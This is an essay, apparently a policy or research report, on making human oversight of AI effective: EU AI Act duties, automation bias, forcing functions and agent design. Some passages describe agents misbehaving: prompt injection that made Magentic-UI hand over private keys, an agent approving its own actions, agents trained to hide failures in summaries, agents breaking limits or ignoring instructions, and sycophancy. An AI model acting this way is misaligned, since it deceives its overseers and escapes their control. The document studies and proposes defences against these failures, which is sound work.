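| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can move any applicant up or down | She has grounds to do so only if she has read the application properly |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can pause the tool | She can, but then has 200 unsorted applications and the same deadline |

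If she needs ten minutes to read an application properly, she can read 48 a day, or 24%. She will probably choose those near the top, since she has to find people to invite. Nobody then properly reads the application of a suitable candidate whom the tool has wrongly placed 150th, even though the recruiter has the power to correct the ranking.

Discrimination is even harder for the recruiter to notice. Suppose the tool recommends 12 of 100 male applicants and 8 of 100 female applicants one day. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. If the totals after 20 working days are 240 of 2,000 men and 160 of 2,000 women, chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 times. The difference could still reflect qualifications, so somebody would have to investigate it. But the recruiter could have approved each recommendation for sensible reasons without ever learning of the pattern.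 Somebody has to add up the recommendations for men and women, and the employer's duty to monitor the system is a better basis for this than the recruiter's review of individual applicants.

The provider could argue that it has met Article 14 by supplying the manual, the warning and the controls. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. In this example, the provider has to make the recruiter aware of automation bias, but her employer decides how many applications she gets. Article 26 doesn't set a maximum workload. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but employers can't count on that.

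Providers could make the duty more concrete by setting workload limits in the instructions for use. If the instructions limited a recruiter to 50 applications a day, an employer that gave her 200 would be ignoring instructions that Article 26 requires it to follow. But the provider has a commercial reason not to set such a limit, since it sells the tool partly to save recruiters' time. It may also know too little to write good instructions. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, warn that the maker of the underlying model may not supply the technical information needed to show compliance.

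### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act requires "effective" oversight but doesn't define the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions, each to a degree that suits the situation.

She needs what they call causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A working stop button counts, even if using it has significant drawbacks, but a disconnected one doesn't. The recruiter has this power because the employer respects her changes to the ranking and she can pause the tool.

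She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Her oversight fails mainly here, because she doesn't have time to read most applications and nobody gives her the totals that might reveal discrimination. A better override button wouldn't help, because she doesn't know when to press it.

The third condition, self-control, means that the recruiter can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The recruiter may meet this condition in the morning but not after reviewing 150 similar applications.

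Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. Sterz and colleagues give an example of a conflict in recruitment. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite more applicants who look less suitable, a manager who has to invite only the best has a reason not to correct it. The recruiter has a similar problem, because reconsidering applicants slows down the work her manager measures. If she also had to write a report each time she overruled the tool, she might keep quiet about doubts she couldn't easily justify.

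Sterz and colleagues find that Articles 14 and 26 reflect the first three conditions but contain almost nothing about intentions. They also note that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission matters for the recruiter because she can't judge a score without reading the application behind it.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. On their account, the recruiter isn't responsible for a wrongful rejection that she had no real chance to discover. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. These were only the participants' own perceptions, and an employer or a court might still blame the person who clicked "reject".

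### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such blame is one reason oversight rules can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not reliably do what any of these rules assumed. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduced automation bias in some studies but didn't eliminate it.

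Green argues that requiring people to oversee a system they can't correct gives everyone else a false sense of security. An agency can buy a flawed system, point to the human check when critics object, and blame the employee when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed. The investigators, who hadn't chosen the system, could have been more careful, but the chief had also admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

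A different problem arose in Wisconsin, where the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided that the estimate did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green responds that a score is useless unless it changes some decisions, and that it must then be good enough to do so. The same argument applies when an employer buys a ranking tool.

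Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. They would also need evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A system that violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the task would not be approved, no matter who oversees it.

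A private employer could adopt the first part. It could give 400 past applications to experienced recruiters who have plenty of time and don't see the tool's ranking, then give the same applications to other recruiters who use the tool under the usual workload. If the second group chose few of the suitable applicants whom the tool had ranked low, the employer would know that its human check was weak. But experienced recruiters can be biased too, so their choices aren't a perfect standard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) also notes that nobody has an objective answer to how safe is "safe enough". Public approval is harder to apply to a company, although a regulator could ask to see the test results.

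Human oversight sometimes works. Green cites a study of a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the other studies he cites concern older prediction tools rather than language models. But in the newer experiments with programmers and permission prompts, reviewers missed most of the errors, so there is little reason to think language models have solved the problem.

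### The case for keeping the requirement

Without Article 14, a provider could sell an employer a ranking tool that gives recruiters no way to overrule a score or pause the system. A recruiter who catches only some errors still helps the applicants affected, as long as nobody uses her presence to excuse a worse tool. She may also recognise an unusual case, such as an applicant whose career gap the model has treated as a lack of commitment. Sterz and colleagues warn against giving up human oversight before anyone knows when it is effective, and cite cases in which operators identified a machine's errors.

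The Act also gives providers separate duties, including on risk management, data quality, documentation and accuracy. Article 14 gives overseers a particular role where risks remain after the provider has met these duties. A provider therefore can't lawfully rely on a careful recruiter to make up for poor data. This answers part of Green's objection, but only if regulators enforce the providers' duties.

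*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. This makes the word "effective" useful but also hard to apply. To apply it, a regulator could ask an employer how often its recruiters change a ranking, how long they spend on each application and whether anyone has tested what they miss.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) gives further reasons for human oversight, including dignity, accountability and public trust. It notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. That is a good reason for oversight only if the human makes a difference. An applicant who accepts a rejection because she believes someone read her application has been misled if the recruiter looked only at the AI system's score.

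The disagreement with Green is smaller than it first appears. He doesn't want to abandon human oversight either, but he objects to accepting it as a safeguard without evidence. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a provider to test whether overseers catch errors, though regulators could treat such a test as the natural way to show that oversight is effective. That would keep the legal duty and adopt the strongest part of Green's proposal.

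### Other legal duties of human review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, covers some of the same decisions. With some exceptions, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* contrasts this wording, which concerns whether a human took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether the oversight works. Someone who supervises the tool without approving every case may therefore protect applicants better than a recruiter who approves all 200.

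Green points out that a person who rubber-stamps the machine's decisions might satisfy a literal reading of Article 22. European and British data protection authorities have rejected that reading and require meaningful human involvement. But to rely on Article 22, a rejected job applicant must first suspect that no person properly considered her application, which she can rarely know. Where the law lets people request a human review afterwards, they need the knowledge and time to ask for it, and the job may already be filled by then.

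Several US states have introduced human review for AI systems used by public bodies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as building such rules, along with inventories of systems and assessments of their effects. Washington State had already required "meaningful human review" of important decisions government agencies make with facial recognition. These rules concern government, so they wouldn't generally protect someone applying to a private company. Spatola wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after repeated use, and to check that officials have enough time to examine its output.

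## Making people think before they accept an answer

The EU can require that a recruiter be able to overrule a ranking, but no law can make her think before she accepts it. Some designers try to make people think with interface steps called cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to accept the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They knew of no earlier design made for this purpose that had been shown to reduce overreliance on AI.

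### Answer first, wait, or ask

In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient in three cases out of four.

Some participants used a plain design that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. One version of it also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. Other participants got the same suggestion and explanation with a forcing function, which made them give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. Another group worked without AI. The table shows how often participants found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

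| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with these designs and 64% with the plain ones. But people who had never seen the wrong advice did much better than either group, and across all questions the forcing designs were no better than the plain ones.

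The two rows can both be true only if the forcing designs also made people less accurate on questions without wrong advice. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so the table implies that people were right on about 72% of the others with the plain designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. A loss of five points on three-quarters of the questions nearly cancels a gain of 19 points on the remaining quarter. Forcing would therefore be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it might in a hospital, but it didn't make these participants better at the task overall.

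Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. Each design had only about 44 users, who saw three wrong suggestions each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The confidence statement did no better than a plain explanation.

The researchers also used a short questionnaire to split participants at the median into people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions helped both groups find the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effort, and from 9% to 26% among the others). But only those who enjoy effort became significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this comes from the harder part of the task, where hardly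 anyone did well.

The averages barely show the best-known result, that people liked the most effective designs least. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 3.78 for the plain designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs, a difference that could be due to chance. The claim rests on a correlation showing that people who did better on questions with wrong advice tended to like and trust the system less. They may have disliked the effort, but catching the system in a mistake is also a good reason to like it less. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, who rated the forcing designs significantly lower although they gained the most from them.

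### When an explanation is worth reading

Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, even though they are supposed to let people see for themselves that a suggestion is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check. For example, someone estimating the calories in a meal can guess from a photo, or check the AI's list of ingredients and their calories against the same photo. Both take about the same effort, while accepting the AI's number takes none.

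They tested this with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze, helped by a simulated AI that was usually right four times in five. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, the drawn route reduced overreliance and also seems to have raised the share of correct answers.

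The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the drawing changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that catches and corrects every error is worth an average of 10 cents per answer at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so people have little financial reason to spend a minute checking at the lower rate.

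Forcing functions fit the same account, because they make it harder to accept a suggestion without thinking. A good explanation helps by making the suggestion easier to check. A designer can combine the two, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their experiment, where every forcing design also showed an explanation.

The mazes make explanations look more useful than they are with language models. A wrong route always crossed a wall, but a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that models gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words. Reading such an explanation carefully doesn't help much, because it contains no clear sign of the error, as a crossed wall did in the mazes.

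### Warnings, sources and questions beside a model's answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which language models' prose explanations made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation reduced overreliance, which suggests that people read explanations and react when they notice a fault. Clickable sources worked best, increasing reliance on correct answers and reducing it on incorrect ones. We would expect this from the maze experiments, because a source gives the reader something outside the model's text to compare the answer with and saves her the search.

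A design has to pass both halves of this test, which correspond to the two rates of appropriate reliance. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100 and its users accept every answer. If a warning makes them reject a tenth of the answers at random, they avoid 2 wrong answers but also reject 8 right ones. Their overreliance has fallen, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

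Something like this may have happened in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a randomised experiment with 400 people. They answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The advice came with a general warning about relying on it, with its uncertain passages highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. All three changes made people accept wrong advice less often, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, so there must have been losses elsewhere. In some cases people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. Because everyone answered alone first, the effects may be larger or smaller for people who see the advice before they settle on an answer.

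Critical questions demand more of the user than a warning does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to work out what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

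Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. It produced the fewest wrong acceptances, and the "what if" question produced the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that had no question. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts. So the experiment is evidence that the assumptions question works better than the "what if" question, but much weaker evidence that asking either is better than asking none.

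A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the assumptions question *lowered* the odds of a correct verdict to less than half the odds without a question. People also did better on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, the opposite of what the raw figures show. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts in this model, but unless they clear this up, it is not a sound basis for choosing a design.

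Participants thought the "what if" question was the more helpful of the two, although they accepted the most wrong answers when it was asked. They did not find the task more demanding with questions than without.

Two other designs have less evidence. Partial explanations leave out some of the AI's reasoning, so the reader has to supply it. Ghosh and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that such designs have reduced overreliance, sometimes without making people less accurate. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", AI-written criticisms and alternatives that appear beside an AI's suggestions. The 24 participants, who were drawing up shortlists, reflected more on their choices, but the researchers left measuring the size of the effect to later work, so they don't know whether people accepted fewer wrong suggestions or rejected more good ones.

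Forcing people to think can also backfire. *Who Does What?* cites research in which it may have made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the option the machine recommends. A person may therefore think longer about that option and still know nothing about the others.

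### What direct answers do over time

Most of these experiments measure whether people accept an answer when they see it. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, examined what happens after people get used to a chatbot's help. He compared a chatbot that gave only instructions, one that gave only answers, and one that gave both. In a later article for policymakers, Spatola writes that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors.

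Relying more on a system that has been right so far is reasonable, but people who miss obvious errors have probably become complacent. A better explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it, so Spatola's result is a reason to prefer designs that prompt the user to do something. The result also means a company can't judge a direct-answer tool by its first weeks, when work is faster and people are still alert.

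Researchers have mostly tested forcing functions in single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, so we don't know whether they keep people alert for longer. Someone who has to name an assumption 30 times a day may soon type the first thing that comes to mind, just as developers approve permission prompts without reading them. Letting people decide when to ask for help may not protect them for long either. In a three-month study of chess learners described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, learners who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who got its help only at controlled moments improved by 64%. The study measured learning, not the acceptance of wrong advice, but it shows that people find it hard to ration a convenient tool.

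### Approving the summary of a contract

This example, with invented figures, shows how these designs might work in an office. A purchasing manager has to approve AI-written summaries of 100 supplier contracts. Ten of the summaries contain a serious error, such as a notice period of 30 days where the contract says 90.

With a smooth design, she sees the summary and an "Approve" button. With a linked design, each statement in the summary links to the clause it comes from. With an answer-first design, she has to find the notice period, price and limit on liability in the contract and type them in before the summary appears.

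| Design | Time per summary | Total time | Errors caught | Sound summaries sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 2 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Linked | 4 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Answer first | 10 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 7 of 10 | 6 of 90 |

The manager misses half the errors with the linked design because she doesn't open every link. With the answer-first design she can hardly miss a wrong notice period, but she may still miss an error in a term she wasn't asked about. She also sends back more summaries that were correct, because she sometimes misreads the contract and trusts her own answer.

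With the linked design, she spends 200 more minutes than with the smooth one and catches three more errors, or 67 minutes per extra error. With the answer-first design, she spends another 600 minutes and catches two more, or five hours per extra error. If her time costs €60 an hour, the links are worth having when an average error would cost more than €67. The answer-first design is worth having only when an average error would cost more than €300, and that threshold rises somewhat once the company counts the extra sound summaries she sends back.

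These thresholds rise as the AI improves. If only one summary in 100 contained an error, and the manager caught the same share of errors as before, catching each additional error with the answer-first design would take 50 hours and cost €3,000. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to stay vigilant also costs more as an AI system's errors become rarer.

### Users who prefer the smooth version

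The table doesn't show that the answer-first design is hard to sell. Customers notice the ten minutes every time, but they notice a missed error only months later, if at all. A competitor can offer the two-minute version, and a user who tries both for an afternoon will probably prefer it. Relying on user ratings would make the problem worse. Participants in the plan-reviewing experiment preferred the less effective question, and OpenAI's users gave good marks to a model that flattered them.

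An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to accept more friction than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. This is the expert's opinion rather than a measured result, but there is good reason to expect a difference. A hospital or a purchasing department can insist on a slower design because it chooses the software for its staff and pays for their mistakes, whereas a consumer at home can open another app.

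Even an employer can't require much friction unless it also reduces the workload, because a manager who is short of time may type in a guess for the notice period. Forcing functions therefore have to be part of a wider redesign of the work.

### Friction where it matters most

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision a lot. A company could choose those cases based on how high the stakes are, how much doubt there is about the answer, or both.

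Suppose 20 of the 100 contracts are large, and an error costs €50,000 in a large contract and €1,000 in a small one. Errors are equally common in both, so two of the ten errors are in large contracts. The company uses the answer-first design for 20 summaries and the linked design for the rest. It can choose the summaries of the 20 large contracts or the 20 summaries that the AI system marks as doubtful. For the table, suppose also that the doubtful summaries contain six of the ten errors and that the system is equally good at marking errors in large and small contracts.

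| Where the manager answers first | Time | Errors caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 h 40 min | 5.0 | €54,000 |
| 20 large contracts | 8 h 40 min | 5.4 | €74,000 |
| 20 doubtful summaries | 8 h 40 min | 6.2 | About €67,000 |
| Everywhere | 16 h 40 min | 7.0 | €75,600 |

Choosing contracts for the answer-first design by their stakes gives nearly all the benefit of using it on every contract, in about half the time. Choosing by doubt catches more errors, but many are in low-value contracts. If the contracts were all of similar value, doubt would be the better guide. Wharton's article supports choosing by doubt, arguing that oversight takes fewer resources when people can tell where an AI system is likely to fail.

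Going by the system's doubt is also riskier than going by contract size, because it works only if the system marks the summaries that are likely to be wrong. If the marks were no better than chance, they would cover only two of the ten errors, and the manager would prevent a loss of about €58,000, hardly more than with links alone. The manager may also trust a faulty summary more because it has no mark. The size of a contract is much easier to establish, since somebody can look it up before the AI system writes the summary. A company that wants to use doubt as well can first run the system on old contracts whose terms it has already checked, and count how many of the errors are in summaries marked as doubtful.

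## Redesigning the work that people and agents share

Besides adding steps that make people think, researchers have proposed changing the job, including which parts the person keeps and when the agent must stop and ask. Much of their advice comes from older research on pilots and plant operators, and they have tested little of it with AI agents.

### The person as pilot

In the 2023 version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed that people and AI systems share work as a pilot and co-pilot do. The person would make the critical decisions and bear final responsibility, while the AI system would have a "well-defined supporting role". The pilot can give the co-pilot tasks and take them back. The co-pilot also helps to monitor the situation, so each checks the other.

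A spelling checker already works like this. The person writes, and the program checks the text. At the online shop, the clerk would write the reply herself, and the AI system would compare it with the order record and warn her about a wrong deadline. She would stay in practice, and the system would do the tedious monitoring that people do badly, but the shop would save less time than if the system wrote the reply.

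Sellen and Horvitz also want people to maintain the skills they need to take over. They describe China Airlines Flight 006, whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. Airlines use simulators with deliberate faults to make pilots practise diagnosing such problems as well as flying by hand.

The comparison with aviation fails where office work lacks similar training, testing and staffing. Airline pilots need long training and a licence, must keep passing tests, and are few enough for airlines to train them all in simulators. An office worker can start supervising an agent on the day her employer installs it, even if she has never done the work herself. She may also run several agents at once, while a pilot flies one aircraft with a qualified co-pilot.

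Another of their examples shows a danger of the clear hierarchy they recommend. In 1977, junior crew members' reluctance to challenge a KLM captain contributed to the Tenerife airport disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history. An AI assistant acting as co-pilot is a useful backup only if it objects when the person is wrong, and a sycophantic assistant seldom does.

The 2024 version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* concedes that human oversight doesn't always improve results, and that machines may be more accurate than people at some predictions and diagnoses. Sellen and Horvitz still want a person in charge, partly to make clear who is accountable. They also accept automation without detailed oversight where the stakes are low and people understand the system well.

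### Fewer interruptions and a clearer division of tasks

Simkute and colleagues used the same research to look for ways to recover the time people lose when working with generative AI. Users have to write prompts, check output and deal with unwanted suggestions. The tools also tend to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Early autopilots had the same fault. They helped most in level flight but added work during landing, when pilots had to reprogram them and were already busy.

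Researchers have suggested five ways to redesign the work that people and AI systems share. Systems should give continuous feedback on what they are doing and which parts of a request they have used. Users should be able to personalise them, for example by choosing to get suggestions only when they ask. The screen should show how parts of the work depend on each other, an approach called ecological interface design. An accounts program could show an invoice beside the order and the delivery note, and mark the amounts that don't match. Systems should interrupt people at natural breaks, and always make clear which tasks the person is doing and which the system is doing.

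The advice about interruptions has the most direct experimental support. In the cited studies, people responded faster to interruptions that came between parts of a task, and a short warning helped them resume their main work sooner. Another cited study found that advertising writers produced worse text when the AI wrote most of it than when it only gave feedback. But much of the evidence comes from older automation or early coding assistants, and the remedies are meant to save time, which can conflict with catching errors. For example, an agent that holds all its questions until a convenient moment may send a payment before asking about it.

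### One task in Magentic-UI, from plan to result

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that incorporates some of these ideas. The prototype can use a web browser, run code and work with files. Its lead program, the Orchestrator, divides each job among several specialised agents and treats the user as another member of the team.

In their main example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work:

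1. She types her request. If it is unclear, the system asks a question, and then it drafts a plan in short written steps.
2. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot, then accepts the plan. The agents don't start until she does.
3. An agent opens the booking site in a browser she can see. She takes over, chooses a different seat and hands the browser back.
4. The agent stops so that she can enter her payment details and approve the booking.
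5. She looks through the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, and saves the plan for next time.

Magentic-UI asks for approval only when an action might be harmful or hard to undo. Its developers put each kind of action into one of three classes. Scrolling down a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button may have little effect or may buy something, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask the user. This spares the user many unnecessary prompts, but if the model mistakes a purchase for a harmless click, the agent can make the purchase without asking.

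Planning together lets a user correct a misunderstanding before the agent has worked from it for ten minutes. But the plan doesn't limit what the agent does. Mozannar and colleagues often saw an agent do more in a step than its description implied, and some users complained that the system ignored their changes.

### Simulated users and real ones

The best-known result comes from 162 questions in GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. The test used language models in place of human users.

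| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information | 51.9% |

The extra information included a plan written by a person, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it still did in 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI finished. In 18% of all tasks, or about 29 questions, Magentic-UI gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The whole gain over working alone was about 35 questions, so most of it could have come from the simulated user's access to the answers.

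Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. But people can also be busy or mistaken, or not know the answer. The test suggests that an agent benefits from help from someone who knows more, but it doesn't show whether a person would notice the agent's errors.

Twelve real users also tried the system for an hour each. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Half of the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Only five said they would like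 to use the system frequently. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught or whether anyone saved time.

They also tried 24 attacks, and none succeeded while the safeguards were on, though outsiders might find attacks that the researchers didn't think of. With the safeguards off, instructions hidden in web pages made the agent hand over private security keys. The agent could also log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so a company that relies on approvals should make sure the agent can't access the approval controls.

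### How tired approvals could shape the next agent

Magentic-UI works well only if the person answering its questions is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down, and they warn that this could make the agents worse too, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it in training.

Suppose that an agent has failed at one step of a job. Its summary can report the failure or leave it out. With invented figures, reviewers approve the two summaries this often:

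| Summary | Alert reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the failed step | 80% | 85% |
| Leaves it out | 60% | 95% |

If tired reviewers do more than two-thirds of the reviewing, a summary that hides a failure gets more approvals overall than one that reports it. Training on those approvals makes such summaries more common, so later reviewers see even fewer warning signs, even though no developer wanted this.

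Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop. They have not measured it in a working agent, but they cite evidence for parts of it, including studies of sycophancy and of agents that conceal their failures. They propose checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing before using those approvals for training. A developer could, for instance, have rested experts re-examine a random sample of them.

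### Six groups of measures

They also collected measures that developers and employers could take, and sorted them into six groups. The right-hand column shows how much support each group has.

| Group | Example | Origin and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's | Tested with AI suggestions, with mixed results |
| Choice of what needs sign-off | The agent acts alone within limits, and a person reviews related actions together | Recent practice and design work on agents |
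| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Borrowed from baggage screening; two other measures are new |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Borrowed from fields such as aviation; little evidence for AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts | Borrowed from research on attention and from rules for flight crews |
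| Roles | The reviewer gains nothing by approving | Mostly argument, including Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions |

Both new measures are forms of monitoring. An employer could track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since reviewers who stop asking questions may have stopped reviewing. It could also check whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which would be a sign of the training loop. Mitchell and colleagues did not test either measure or the combination of the six groups.

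A small study supports their attention to roles. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where the system was likely to be wrong, or to make sure it graded borderline answers fairly. They also wanted clear responsibilities and colleagues to talk to. The workshops collected opinions and don't show that a more satisfying job leads to fewer missed errors, but frustration gives reviewers another reason to approve the system's work without checking it.

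### Whether better tools or better models would be enough

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt and that reviewers only need better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. They partly agree with the second objection, and several of their own measures are tools. But no explanation or screen design makes up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

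This reply is convincing for tools that depend on the reader but weaker for tools that don't, such as the automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. A spending limit works as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. Companies should use such tools wherever they can state in advance what must not happen, leaving reviewers the cases that need judgement.

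Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this to be possible, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. Agents do still exceed their limits. The paper cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and Ghosh work. But current failures and laws don't prove that human oversight will always be necessary.

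Their argument about conflicting wishes is harder to answer. A buyer may want a supplier paid today, while the treasurer wants to keep the money for another 30 days. A more capable agent can follow either instruction, but somebody has to decide whose counts. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on people's preferences could also bring back approval fatigue.

### An agent that pays invoices

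Suppose that a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. It could have an employee approve each payment, which at three minutes per invoice would take 50 hours. Instead it divides the invoices by risk:

| Invoices | Number | Who approves the payment | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €2,000, known supplier, same bank details | 700 | Nobody; the agent pays | None |
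| €2,000 or more, known supplier, same bank details | 260 | A reviewer, in batches of 20 | 4 h 20 min |
| New supplier or changed bank details | 40 | A reviewer, one at a time | 6 h 40 min |

The payment system enforces the limits, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, as Replit's did. A dishonest supplier could split a €9,000 bill into five invoices of €1,800 to stay under the limit per invoice, so the company also caps the agent's unsupervised payments at €20,000 a day. If the 700 small invoices average €400, they come to about €13,300 per working day, so the cap rarely blocks them. If someone checks the totals every morning, a fault can cost at most €20,000 before anyone can notice it.

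The reviewer spends 20 minutes on each batch. The screen groups invoices by supplier and shows each amount beside the order and the last few payments, so a doubled price stands out more than it would in a single prompt. Batching also adds a risk, because one careless click can release 20 payments. The reviewer must be able to hold back a single invoice without delaying the rest.

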